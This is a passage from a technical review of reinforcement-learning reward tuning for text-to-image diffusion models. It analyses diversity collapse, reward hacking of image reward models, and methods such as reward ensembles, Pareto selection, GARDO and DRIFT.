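They conclude that HRF preserves variety at rewards comparable to DDPO's. On the aesthetic score, the standard version's reward was not comparable, since it achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain. An early DDPO checkpoint with the same small gain might have been just as varied. HRF-D is better evidence because it achieved 68% of DDPO's gain, while its Vendi score fell only about an eighth as much as DDPO's. When the reward favored large files, both versions beat DDPO on both reward and variety. The small-file reward does not test for collapse, because DDPO's images became more varied than the base model's.

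The best windows depended on the reward. Aesthetic training worked better with less noisy starting points, while training on either file-size reward worked better with noisier ones. *MixGRPO* (2025) moves a similar window along the denoising steps in group-relative training, updating the model only on the steps inside it.

### Rewards that depend on the early steps

A prompt for four wolves, or for a cat to the left of a dog, specifies the image's composition. If the base model has laid out three wolves in the early steps, the late steps can improve their fur but can hardly add a fourth. Clark and colleagues' model trained on three rewards almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, whereas the base model did so less than half the time. Using the base model for the early steps would probably undo much of that improvement.

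For this reason some researchers train the early steps harder. He and colleagues calculate how much each step contributes to the gradient in ordinary GRPO for flow matching. For a step of length Δt, the contribution is proportional to

√( Δt (1 − t)/t )

With equal step lengths, a step at t = 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much as one at t = 0.9. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) likewise reports that measured gradients grow as the noise falls. He and colleagues multiply the loss at each step by the amount of noise the sampler adds there, which is proportional to √(Δt · t/(1 − t)). The product of the two factors is Δt, so their weighting mostly removes an existing preference for late steps rather than adding one for early steps. Together with their other changes, it gave higher GenEval and PickScore results than Flow-GRPO.

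Savani and colleagues use the reward model to assign credit to each step. They estimate the finished image before and after the step, score both estimates, and use the difference as that step's reward. These differences add up to the total improvement from the starting noise to the final image, and in their measurements the early steps had the largest differences. Training was faster than with Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the same advantage and so reinforces early mistakes that later steps correct. Savani and colleagues describe another method, Granular-GRPO, as training only the first half of the steps.

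The best noise levels to emphasize may also change during a training run. In *Timestep Weighting* (2026), a generator was trained on a reward for matching images to prompts, and its learning gradually shifted from high noise levels toward middle and low ones.

These findings are about reward, and faster learning at the early steps could well mean faster collapse. But favouring the late steps does not necessarily prevent collapse. Ordinary GRPO's updates already favour them, and Flow-GRPO's images still became alike when it trained on PickScore without a penalty. As a compromise, some methods still train the early steps but limit their influence. DiverseGRPO, a group-relative method, penalises departures from the base model more strongly at those steps, and SQDF discounts the reward they receive.

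### Late steps and reward hacking

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, argue that late-step training encourages reward hacking. Their method, Direct-Align, can also train the early steps that ReFL avoids. It starts from a finished image and adds noise that the program stores. The network predicts only a small part of this noise and the program subtracts the rest exactly, so the recovered image is clear enough to score even at high noise levels.

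Shen and colleagues used this method to train three versions of FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, one using the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one using the cleanest quarter, and one using all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three models' images and marked the worst as hacked if it was oversaturated, too smooth or lacking detail. Training on the cleanest quarter led to significantly more hacking. Shen and colleagues attribute this to PickScore giving higher scores to smooth images, which late steps can easily produce.

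Training the early steps did not solve the problem either. In a separate comparison with HPSv2.1 as the reward, annotators rated 5.9% of Direct-Align's images excellent for realism, against 8.2% for the base model and 8.3% for DRaFT, which trained through only the last step. Shen and colleagues got a large improvement in realism only when they also changed the reward, scoring each image by its match to a desired description minus its match to an unwanted one.

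Their result is compatible with that of Barceló and colleagues because the two groups looked for different failures. Updates at early steps can make image layouts alike, and updates at late steps can give every image an artificial surface. A developer who trains only the late steps still needs some protection against artificial surfaces.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, skip updates at both the start and the end of denoising. Their add-on, AdaScope, begins updates when the match between the estimated image and the prompt stabilizes, and ends them when the estimated reward levels off. On average, updates ran from about step 5 to step 32. Adding AdaScope to four reinforcement-learning methods raised LPIPS diversity at equal reward in all eight comparisons. At an aesthetic score of 7, DDPO's diversity rose from 0.581 to 0.672. The smallest increase was DPOK's at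 a PickScore of 22, from 0.639 to 0.651. Training also reached the target rewards in less time, so part of the benefit may come from making fewer updates. The comparison does not separate the effects of skipping the early and late steps.

### A different reward for each stage

In later work with an overlapping team, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, train every step but change the reward along the way. Their method, stage-guided per-step optimization (SGPO), finds two boundaries from the signal-to-noise ratio and from changes in how well the estimated image matches the prompt. The stages between them have these rewards:

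| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Early | λₜ ‖xₜ − x_T‖², for moving away from the starting noise |
| Middle | r(x₀, c) + Δₜ ‖x̂₀(xₜ) − x̂₀(xₜ₋₁)‖², the ordinary reward plus a bonus for exploration |
| Late | −½ ‖x̂₀(xₜ) − x_base‖², for staying near the base model's image |

Here λₜ grows with the signal-to-noise ratio, and Δₜ is the change in how well the image matches the prompt. The middle stage therefore rewards large changes to the image only when they improve that match.

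The exploration bonus is a weak safeguard against collapse. It compares successive estimates along one denoising path, so a model could receive it by making the same large changes every time and ending at the same image. The late reward is more promising if x_base comes from the same starting noise as the tuned model's image, because each image then stays near its own counterpart, and the counterparts differ. The paper's definition requires only that the two images share a prompt. If their starting noises were independent, the squared distance would be smallest, on average, for an image near the mean of the base model's outputs, so the late stage would itself reduce variety.

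Yan, Peng and colleagues used each method to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor until its images scored close to 6. SGPO's LPIPS diversity was 0.653, compared with 0.646 for the base model and 0.601 for DDPO. But DPOK, which uses an ordinary KL penalty, reached 0.643 at nearly the same reward. SGPO had a larger lead over DPOK on the Inception Score, 29.8 against 28.2. This score rises when a classifier identifies each image confidently and the images fall into many classes, so it mixes quality with variety and is weak evidence about images for a single prompt.

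An ablation with PickScore as the reward gives mixed evidence on the late stage. Adding the late reward to the middle reward alone lowered the Inception Score from 22.6 to 22.2, but adding it to the early and middle rewards raised the score from 23.5 to 23.9.

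## Combining several reward models

Restricting training to some denoising steps does not correct the reward model's mistakes. For example, PickScore gives smooth images high scores, and a tuned generator will exploit that wherever training allows it. Combining several reward models addresses such mistakes more directly, because the others may not overrate an image that one model overrates. This helps against reward hacking but much less against diversity collapse, because most ways of combining rewards still give the generator a single score per image to maximise.

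### What averaging can correct

Suppose each of K reward models returns an image's true quality plus an error. If every error has variance s² and any two have correlation c, the error in their average has variance

s² ( c + (1 − c)/K )

Averaging three reward models cuts the error variance to a third of a single model's if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation c between each pair of models' errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to two-thirds, and adding more models cannot bring it below half. Averaging does not remove the error the models share, and reward tuning pushes the generator toward images on which that error is large.

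The common preference models probably share a good deal of error. HPSv2 and PickScore start from the same version of CLIP, an image-text network, and the aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP's features. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP. Adding ImageReward to PickScore should therefore correct more error than adding HPSv2 would.

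Averaging reward models does not prevent collapse, because the average is itself a reward function, and the proof that maximising expected reward leads to a single image applies to it too. The table gives two reward models' scores for four images of a lighthouse, and three ways to combine each pair of scores into one number.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
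| Neon poster | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Harbour at dawn | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Storm at sea | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Blurred snapshot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The neon poster has the highest mean score, which may be due to a fault in model A. The harbour scores highest under the minimum and the penalised mean, so the choice of rule changes which image wins but still leaves only one winner.

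The reward dropout that Clark and colleagues tried is a good test of this, because it turns the aesthetic predictor into a very large ensemble of thinned networks. At their dropout rate of 95%, standard dropout multiplies the output of each remaining unit by 20 to compensate. For a layer that computes Σ wᵢhᵢ, the mean output over all dropout masks is therefore still Σ wᵢhᵢ, while the variance is 19 Σ wᵢ²hᵢ². Individual scores become very noisy, but training averages them over many images. That average hardly changes, so the generator still collapsed. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether ensembles prevent reward hacking, because all the thinned networks come from one predictor and share its errors.

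Averaging reward models under a KL penalty can preserve some variety. The optimal odds between two images are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in combined reward. If one reward model scores the first image 0.1 higher and another scores the second 0.1 higher, the average gap is zero and the base model's odds are unchanged. Summing the rewards instead of averaging them widens the gap where the models agree. Two gaps of 0.1 add up to 0.2, which at β = 0.1 raises the factor from 2.7 to 7.4. Adding a second reward at full weight in effect weakens the KL penalty.

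### Weighted sums

In their largest run, Clark and colleagues weighted PickScore by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the aesthetic score by 0.05. The weights differ so much because the three rewards' gradients do, and the team chose them by looking at images from a few settings. The tuned model sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Group-relative training has the same difficulty with scale. If half the images in a group pass an object check worth 1 point, that reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. A preference score might vary by only 0.01 within the group. If the two rewards are weighted equally, the preference score does little more than rank images that got the same result on the object check.

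Liang and colleagues handle differences in scale by giving their critic a separate output for each reward. The critic is a network that takes a noisy image and predicts the reward the finished image will get. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, separate outputs gave a GenEval score of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for a single shared output, and also gave higher scores on the other two trained rewards. They then compared training on one reward at a time with training on three at equal weights, running each for 300 iterations. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, which is why the base model scores so low.

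| Training | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| GRPO, one reward per run | 0.301 | 0.360 | 0.96 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.77 |
| Critic, one reward per run | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.98 |
| Critic, all three rewards | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.92 |

Joint training with equal weights produced a smaller gain on every reward than training on that reward alone. The critic kept 93% of its single-reward gain on GenEval but only 73% on HPSv2.1, while GRPO kept 75% and 89%. The balance between rewards therefore depended on the training algorithm as well as the weights.

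In Liang and colleagues' sample images, adding a human-preference reward restored the backgrounds that were missing after training on GenEval alone. They conclude that the extra reward makes hacking milder and later but does not end it, and they still recommend early stopping. Some of the delay may be due to slower training, since the joint runs had gained less on each reward by the final iteration. They give the same explanation for the KL penalty. Separating slower training from a direct effect on hacking would require comparing runs at equal GenEval score, with a held-out reward and a measure of variety, neither of which they report.

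Other experiments with summed rewards gave similar results. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), training on HPSv2 tended to oversaturate images, and adding a CLIP score to the reward reduced this hacking but did not eliminate it. *T2I-R1* (2025) studies a generator that builds images from tokens instead of denoising them. Eight graduate students ranked images by visual appeal alone and preferred those from models trained on two or three rewards to those from models trained on one. The paper suggests that several rewards act as an implicit regulariser. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes tuning a generator on an aesthetic reward and a prompt-matching reward together, while keeping a KL penalty in the objective.

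*Strong Reward Only* disputes the assumption that combining several rewards inherently prevents hacking. It reports that the outcome depends critically on how reliable each reward model is. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) adds that pursuing one overall target can itself cause hacking when the rewards have different upper limits. This could happen, for example, if one reward reaches its ceiling and the sum can then rise only through a weaker reward model whose score can still be exploited.

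### Penalising disagreement

A sum ignores whether the reward models agree. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, treat disagreement as a sign that the score is unreliable. Their method, TextNorm, first checks each reward model against contrasting prompts. For "two dogs", a language model might write "three dogs" and "three cats". If c₀ is the real prompt and c₁ to cₘ are the contrasting ones, the adjusted score of image x is

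exp( r(c₀, x)/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( r(cⱼ, x)/τ )

where the sum includes the real prompt and τ sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. Suppose one image scores 1.0 for "two dogs" and 0.9 for "three dogs", and another scores 0.8 and 0.3. With τ = 0.1 and only these two prompts, the adjusted scores are 0.73 and 0.99. The second image now ranks higher, because its raw score depends much more on the number of dogs.

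The adjusted scores all lie between 0 and 1, which makes different reward models easier to combine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues average the adjusted scores from ImageReward and PickScore, and for some types of prompt they also subtract λ times the variance between the two. The last column of the lighthouse table shows this penalty at λ = 1.

To test the scores, the team had three annotators judge each of 27,500 images for 550 prompts. PickScore alone had an average AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen good image outscores a bad one) of 0.764. Contrasting prompts raised this to 0.780, and adding the ensemble raised it to 0.822, so the ensemble contributed more than the prompts. Contrast with random prompts lowered it to 0.641. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the team lightly tuned τ and λ using alignment measures from the same benchmark.

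The team then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the combined score. When they trained it on the best-scoring images from the base model, annotators gave it about twice as many wins for matching the prompt, with similar image quality. DDPO improved prompt matching even more but reduced image quality.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues suspect this happened because their annotators had mainly judged whether images matched the prompts. The formula suggests another cause. If a beautiful image gets the same bonus b under every prompt, each exponential is multiplied by exp(b/τ), which cancels. TextNorm therefore removes any part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt, including much of the reward for attractiveness. Combining two reward models cannot restore that part, because TextNorm has removed it from both.

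Taking the minimum of the scores penalises disagreement more harshly. It needs no λ, but the rewards must be on a common scale, and one badly calibrated model can determine every result.

### Pareto selection

Pareto selection requires no reward weights. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. In the lighthouse table, the harbour dominates the blurred snapshot, but the poster, harbour and storm do not dominate one another. Those three form the Pareto front, and training can reinforce all of them.

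Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Pareto-optimal selection to reward tuning for image generators in *Parrot*. They argue that hand-set reward weights are hard to adjust and can over-optimise some metrics. *Parrot* learns from the Pareto-optimal images in each batch while training a second network to expand the user's prompt.

Later methods apply related ideas to preference pairs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* describes two of them. CaPO calibrates the rewards against one another, and BalancedPO takes a majority vote among them. According to the paper, such methods often need extra modules or extensive relabelling of image pairs. It instead uses optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions with as little movement as possible, to move whole batches toward the Pareto front. *POCA* (2026) sorts images into Pareto sets to remove ambiguous training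 signals for a generator that renders text. *ParetoSlider* (2026) aims to provide continuous control over the rewards, so that the developer doesn't have to fix one balance for every user.

A Pareto front has more than one winner, which a single score almost never does, but it protects variety only among images that represent different trade-offs between the rewards. Suppose a fifth lighthouse image, with the view from a cliff, scores 0.59 and 0.49. The harbour image beats it by 0.01 on both rewards, so the cliff image drops out, even though no one could confidently call it worse. Two equally good compositions both stay on the front only if the reward models happen to rank them in opposite orders.

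Selection also becomes less strict with more rewards. In a batch of 24 images with unrelated rewards, about four images are on the front with two rewards and about eight with three. A faulty reward model can also put bad images on the front, such as the neon poster, because an image with the highest score on any one reward is never dominated, barring ties.

### Mixing trained weights

Developers can also tune a separate copy of the generator on each reward and combine the copies afterwards. Clark and colleagues did this with LoRA weights trained on PickScore and on HPSv2. Each layer then computes

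W_base + a · B₁A₁ + b · B₂A₂

where the subscripts mark the two training runs. They tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for a and b, and the images changed smoothly from one style to the other. No further training was necessary, and generation took no longer than with one model. Adding the two models' noise predictions at every step would have been an alternative, but it requires running both networks.

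Setting a = b = 0.5 halves any change that only one run made and fully keeps any change that both runs made. If the hacks are specific to each reward model and the improvements are common to both, mixing therefore weakens the hacks and keeps the improvements, much as averaging rewards reduces the errors specific to each model. This is exact for the weights but only approximate for the images, and the approximation gets worse as the changes get larger.

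Mixing two tuned models may not undo diversity collapse as it might an error peculiar to one of them. Even if the two models collapsed to different pictures for the same prompt, the mixture is not guaranteed to recover the range between them, and any loss of variety common to both can survive the mixing. Clark and colleagues judged the mixtures only from sample images, which combined the saturation and detail of the two models.

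### Flattening a single reward model

The worst case can also range over small changes to one image instead of over several reward models. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image raises a network's score without improving anything a person can see. They replace the reward with its lowest value nearby:

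min r(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ < ρ ≈ r( x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖ )

To first order, this equals r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so the method penalises images where the reward is steep. It moves the image one small step in a direction that lowers the reward and computes the training gradient there. It also moves the generator's weights to slightly worse values before computing the gradient. Neither step requires retraining the reward model.

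In a run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward, steepness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward over training. Any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so comparisons between finished models are better evidence. On Stable Diffusion XL, flattening raised ReFL's trained HPSv2.1 score from 31.2 to 32.7 and its held-out ImageReward score from 1.04 to 1.11. A method that only restrained the generator would have lowered the trained reward, so flattening probably also makes the gradients more useful, as Kim and Sim intended.

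They also tested flattening with several rewards combined, using the weights from Clark and colleagues. When ReFL was trained on HPSv2, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor, flattening raised the held-out ImageReward score from 1.198 to 1.226. The same table suggests that adding a reward does not always help. Without flattening, adding the aesthetic predictor to the other two rewards changed ReFL's score from 1.197 to 1.198 and lowered that of DRTune, another gradient method, from 1.217 to 1.192. The aesthetic predictor may have added little because it ignores the prompt and, like the other two, is built on CLIP.

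Flattening is not designed to prevent collapse. The flattened reward still scores images one at a time, and the best-performing radius was 0.01, far too small to connect one composition with another. Kim and Sim did not measure variety within prompts, but they computed FID against the base model's images. Flattening lowered FID from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

### GARDO: deciding which images to penalise

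He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use extra reward models in *GARDO* without training on them. They start from the odds formula for the reward-weighted distribution. When the trained reward ranks two images as people would, favouring the higher-scoring one is not reward hacking. They conclude that only images with misleading rewards need a KL penalty, and that penalising the rest wastes training time.

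GARDO, short for gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization, finds suspicious images by comparing ranks. For each image it computes w, the share of the batch that the image outscores on the trained reward, and the same share for two auxiliary models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The uncertainty is

U = w − ½ ( w_aesthetic + w_ImageReward )

An image that ranks above 95% of the batch on the trained reward but above only 30% and 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.60. Using ranks makes the rewards comparable without weights. At the start of training, only the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty receive the KL penalty.

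This share then grows by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds its highest value over the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below its lowest. Under the published formula, this average is a poor measure of how trustworthy the reward is. Without ties, win rates average about one half for every reward model, so they cancel over a batch. Only ties on the trained reward change the average, and ties become common once most images pass a rule-based check. In practice the share stayed near 10%.

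GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one after 100 training steps, or sooner if the divergence exceeds a threshold. A 2,000-step run therefore resets the reference at least about 20 times. Because the reference is recent, the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it ends up from the base model.

Neither mechanism does much to stop the collapse itself. For the images without a penalty, training simply maximises reward, and a perfectly accurate reward would still favour a single image. The third part of GARDO addresses this by changing the advantages. It computes each image's cosine distance dᵢ to its nearest neighbour in the group, using features from DINOv3, and sets

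Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ · dᵢ if Aᵢ > 0, and Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ otherwise

Suppose two images both have an advantage of 1, but one is a near copy of another image, at distance 0.05, and the other is at distance 0.30. Multiplying by distance makes the second image's advantage six times as large as the first's. The factor applies only to positive advantages, so a bad image is not rewarded for being unusual. The factor also never makes a positive advantage negative. Unlike adding a diversity bonus, multiplying does not require choosing a weight.

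Because typical distances are well below 1, the formula shrinks every positive advantage, and shrinks those of near copies most, although He, Ye and colleagues describe it as amplifying the advantages of diverse images. In a group that has nearly collapsed, the good images are barely reinforced, while the below-average ones are still pushed down at full strength.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

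While developing GARDO, He, Ye and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO is slightly less prone to reward hacking when advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. This division keeps updates at full strength even when the scores differ by no more than the reward model's noise. Without it, advantages shrink in proportion to the differences between scores, so near ties have little influence on training.

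The main experiments tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and on text rendering for 600. Diversity is the average cosine distance in DINOv3's feature space between images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100. HPSv3, a newer preference model, was not used in training.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
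| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO without the division, with KL | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

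The first three numeric columns are for models trained on GenEval, and the last three are for those trained on text. Removing the division recovered 33% of the lost diversity on text but only 5% on GenEval. The form of the rewards may explain the difference. With a pass-or-fail reward and 24 images per group, the standard deviation is at least 0.2 unless every image ties, so division amplifies differences at most fivefold. The text reward gives partial credit for each letter. If 23 images spell a ten-letter sign correctly and one gets a single letter wrong, the standard deviation is 0.02, and division multiplies the difference by 50. Preference-model scores are even finer-grained, so the effect should be larger for them, but no model in the table was trained on one.

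### How strong the evidence for GARDO is

On GenEval, GARDO matched plain GRPO's reward and ended with more diversity than the base model. Without diversity weighting, GARDO avoided 70% of plain GRPO's loss of diversity. Adding the weighting raised diversity above the base model's level. HPSv3 rose too, so the extra variety did not come from worse images.

The evaluation favours GARDO in two ways. The diversity score uses the same DINOv3 features that training rewarded, so some of the increase may not show up in another feature space or be noticeable to people. The paper also lists the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among its unseen metrics, although both help decide which images get penalised. HPSv3 is a fairer test, and GARDO's HPSv3 score on GenEval, 9.27, is below those of both the base model and the run with a uniform KL penalty.

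That penalised run differs from an ordinary one because it omits the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by 0.2 would have made the reward count five times as much relative to the penalty. GARDO's published algorithm keeps the division, so the 0.81 result probably exaggerates how much a uniform penalty lowers the score. Zhu and colleagues list Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty at 0.95 on the same benchmark, which suggests that part of the penalty's effect is to slow training.

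He, Ye and colleagues give two further reasons to prefer selective penalties. Training instead on a weighted sum of text accuracy, the aesthetic score and ImageReward raised text accuracy much more slowly than GARDO did. They also trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO 9% with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 and 28% without one, and GARDO 38%. A uniform penalty seems to hinder learning abilities that the base model lacks.

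GARDO's effect on diversity depends heavily on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17, compared with the base model's HPSv3 score of 9.70. Diversity was 14.57, compared with 11.78 for DiffusionNFT alone and 13.87 with a uniform KL penalty. The base model's diversity was 21.84, so a third of it was lost even with the diversity weighting.

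## Rewarding variety directly

GARDO gives near copies less credit, but it still maximises a score for single images. A developer can instead make variety part of the reward. Then the proof that the best generator makes only one picture no longer applies, because a generator that repeats itself loses the reward for variety.

Clark and colleagues made an early attempt to reward variety directly by adding a dissimilarity term to the aesthetic score. Ideally, the term would have averaged dissimilarity over every pair of images in the training batch. To save computation, they reversed the order of the batch and compared each image with the one now in its place, so a batch of four gave two pairs. They measured dissimilarity by Euclidean distance and by LPIPS. Neither measure produced satisfactory variety, and a large weight on LPIPS made the images overly stylised.

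The choice of pairs may explain much of the failure. If each image's prompt was drawn uniformly from the 45 animals, only about 1 in 45 pairs showed the same animal. Most pairs showed different animals, such as a cat and a horse, and the model could push those images further apart by exaggerating their styles, without making its cats any more varied.

### What a variety term does to the optimum

Comparing images for the same prompt avoids this problem. In the simplest version, training maximises

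Σ p(x) r(x, c) + λ E[ d(x, x′) ]

where x and x′ are two independent images for prompt c, d is the distance between them, and λ is the weight on variety. If any two different images lie at distance 1, the expected distance is 1 − Σ p(x)². For the three images from the earlier example, with rewards of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, the best shares are as follows.

| λ | Reward 0.30 | Reward 0.29 | Reward 0.10 |
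|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 43% | 12% |

For any λ between 0.005 and 0.195, the optimum keeps both good images and drops the poor one completely. The shares depend linearly on the reward gap, whereas under a KL penalty the odds depend on it exponentially.

Among images with equal reward, the KL optimum keeps the base model's proportions, while the variety term evens them out. But the variety term doesn't depend on the base model, so it doesn't penalize a bizarre image that the reward model overrates. If anything, it favors such an image, which is probably far from all the others.

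### Features, comparisons and credit

The distance is computed in a feature space. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses DreamSim for this. Liu and colleagues also considered the encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to compress images, but its features may miss differences in meaning that people notice.

The images also need something to be compared with, which group-relative training provides by already placing each image in a group. Some earlier work compared images more widely. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned generators on a diversity reward alone in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, which required a reference set of unbiased images. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) included a reward based on the distribution of a whole batch of images in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. A reference set specifies which variety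 is wanted, although someone has to collect it. Comparing images within a group requires no extra data, but the distance between them does not distinguish a new composition from a defect.

Finally, training has to give each image its own share of the set's score. Adding the same group score to every image's reward has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes it. DRIFT, the method from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, uses an image's average distance to the rest of the group, and GARDO uses the distance to its nearest neighbour. Another option is to use the amount the set's score falls when the image is removed.

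Suppose a group of ten lighthouse pictures contains five identical daytime scenes and five identical night scenes, with a distance of 1 between a daytime scene and a night scene. Each picture's average distance to the others is 5/9, or 0.56, but its distance to its nearest neighbour is zero. A score that counts kinds gives no picture credit, because removing any one picture leaves both kinds. The three rules therefore disagree about a group that is already partly varied, but they agree about a lone exception. With nine daytime scenes and one night scene, all three give the night scene a credit of 1 and the daytime scenes little or nothing.

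### How DRIFT works

DRIFT stands for diversity-incentivized reinforcement fine-tuning. It changes GRPO in three places: the images it trains on, the prompts and the advantages.

For each prompt, DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs, for example 16 for a group of eight. To find the tightest cluster, it adds up each image's DreamSim distances to its seven nearest neighbours, then trains on the image with the smallest sum and those seven neighbours. Liu and colleagues call this reward-concentrated sampling, although the selection uses only the images' appearance. They found that the selected groups have a higher average reward and less spread in reward than groups of widely separated images.

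According to the paper, training on the most similar images helps preserve variety because images with outlying rewards would sharpen the distribution too quickly. Another possible reason is that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all eight images share one composition, the update mostly moves probability among versions of that composition and has little effect on other compositions.

The second change adds random noise n to the prompt's embedding e, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator:

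ẽₜ = √w(t) · e + 0.05 · √(1 − w(t)) · n

The time t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the image. The weight w(t) rises from 0 at t = 1 to 1 at t = 0.4 and stays there, so DRIFT disturbs the prompt embedding only in the early steps. It then rescales the disturbed embedding to the original mean and spread. The disturbance is mostly small. At t = 0.7, halfway through the rise, the embedding is 20 times as large as the noise if its entries have a standard deviation of 1. The idea comes from CADS, which adds such noise only during generation.

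The third change is the diversity bonus. An image's bonus is its average squared DreamSim distance to the other images in its group, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit is there because a noisy or broken image can lie very far from the rest. DRIFT standardises the bonus within the group, separately from the reward, and adds the two advantages:

Ã = A_reward + λ A_diversity

with λ = 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This spares the developer from adjusting λ whenever the scale of the reward changes.

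Separate standardisation also weakens the protection against collapse. Suppose a group has six identical harbours and two identical cliffs, and the harbours score slightly higher. However small the gap in reward, the reward advantages are 0.58 for each harbour and −1.73 for each cliff. The diversity advantages are the exact opposite, −0.58 and 1.73. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 0.29 and −0.87, so training still moves toward the harbours, at half the speed. The bonus cannot stop this collapse at any λ below 1. If the unstandardised bonus were added to the reward instead, the collapse would stop at 51% harbours for a gap of 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

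In real groups, rewards also vary among pictures of the same composition, so the gap between compositions makes up less of the standardised reward. The bonus can then outweigh a small gap. The bonus's strength depends on the size of that gap relative to the other variation in reward, so the same λ may preserve much more variety for one prompt than for another.

### What each part of DRIFT contributes

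Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward. The table gives the gain in three measures of diversity at roughly equal reward.

| Parts used | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise | +9% | +15% | +3% |
| Selection | +24% | +29% | +8% |
| Bonus | +50% | +29% | +22% |
| Selection and bonus | +65% | +59% | +28% |
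| All three | +84% | +87% | +31% |

The bonus improves DreamSim diversity and the Vendi score more than any other single part of the method. Its gain is much larger on DreamSim diversity, the measure it rewards, than on CLIP diversity, where selection does equally well. CLIP diversity is not a fully independent check, because DreamSim's features are partly built from CLIP. Still, the full method improves every measure, so its effect is not limited to DreamSim diversity.

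Liu and colleagues also report gains in reward at equal diversity, up to 127% for the full method. They rescale PickScore to run from 0 to 1, which makes these percentages hard to interpret, because a percentage gain depends on which raw score is set to zero.

Training on eight images selected from 16 candidates worked better than training on all 16. Selection reached a DreamSim diversity of 0.582 and a rescaled reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 for the full set, so the benefit comes from the choice of images and not simply from generating more. Generating 16 and selecting eight takes 28% more training time than generating only eight. Choosing widely separated images instead gave a worse trade-off on all four diversity measures.

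Adding noise to the prompt helped during training, but adding it only when generating from the finished model made no noticeable difference. For the bonus, a very small λ preserved too little variety, and a very large one held back the reward. When the clipping limit was low, most images reached it early in training, which weakened the signal and let diversity decay quickly.

DRIFT had higher reward and higher DreamSim diversity than every other tuned model in Liu and colleagues' comparisons, but its images were still less varied than the base model's.

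### Whether the bonus changes the best policy

Liu and colleagues present a theorem that adding the diversity bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A diffusion model's policy is how it denoises at each step. If the theorem were correct, the bonus could not prevent the final collapse, because the optimum without a KL penalty would still be a single image.

The theorem rests on potential-based reward shaping, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. It assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays the model for every change in potential. With no discounting of later rewards, the payments along a path from x_T to x₀ are

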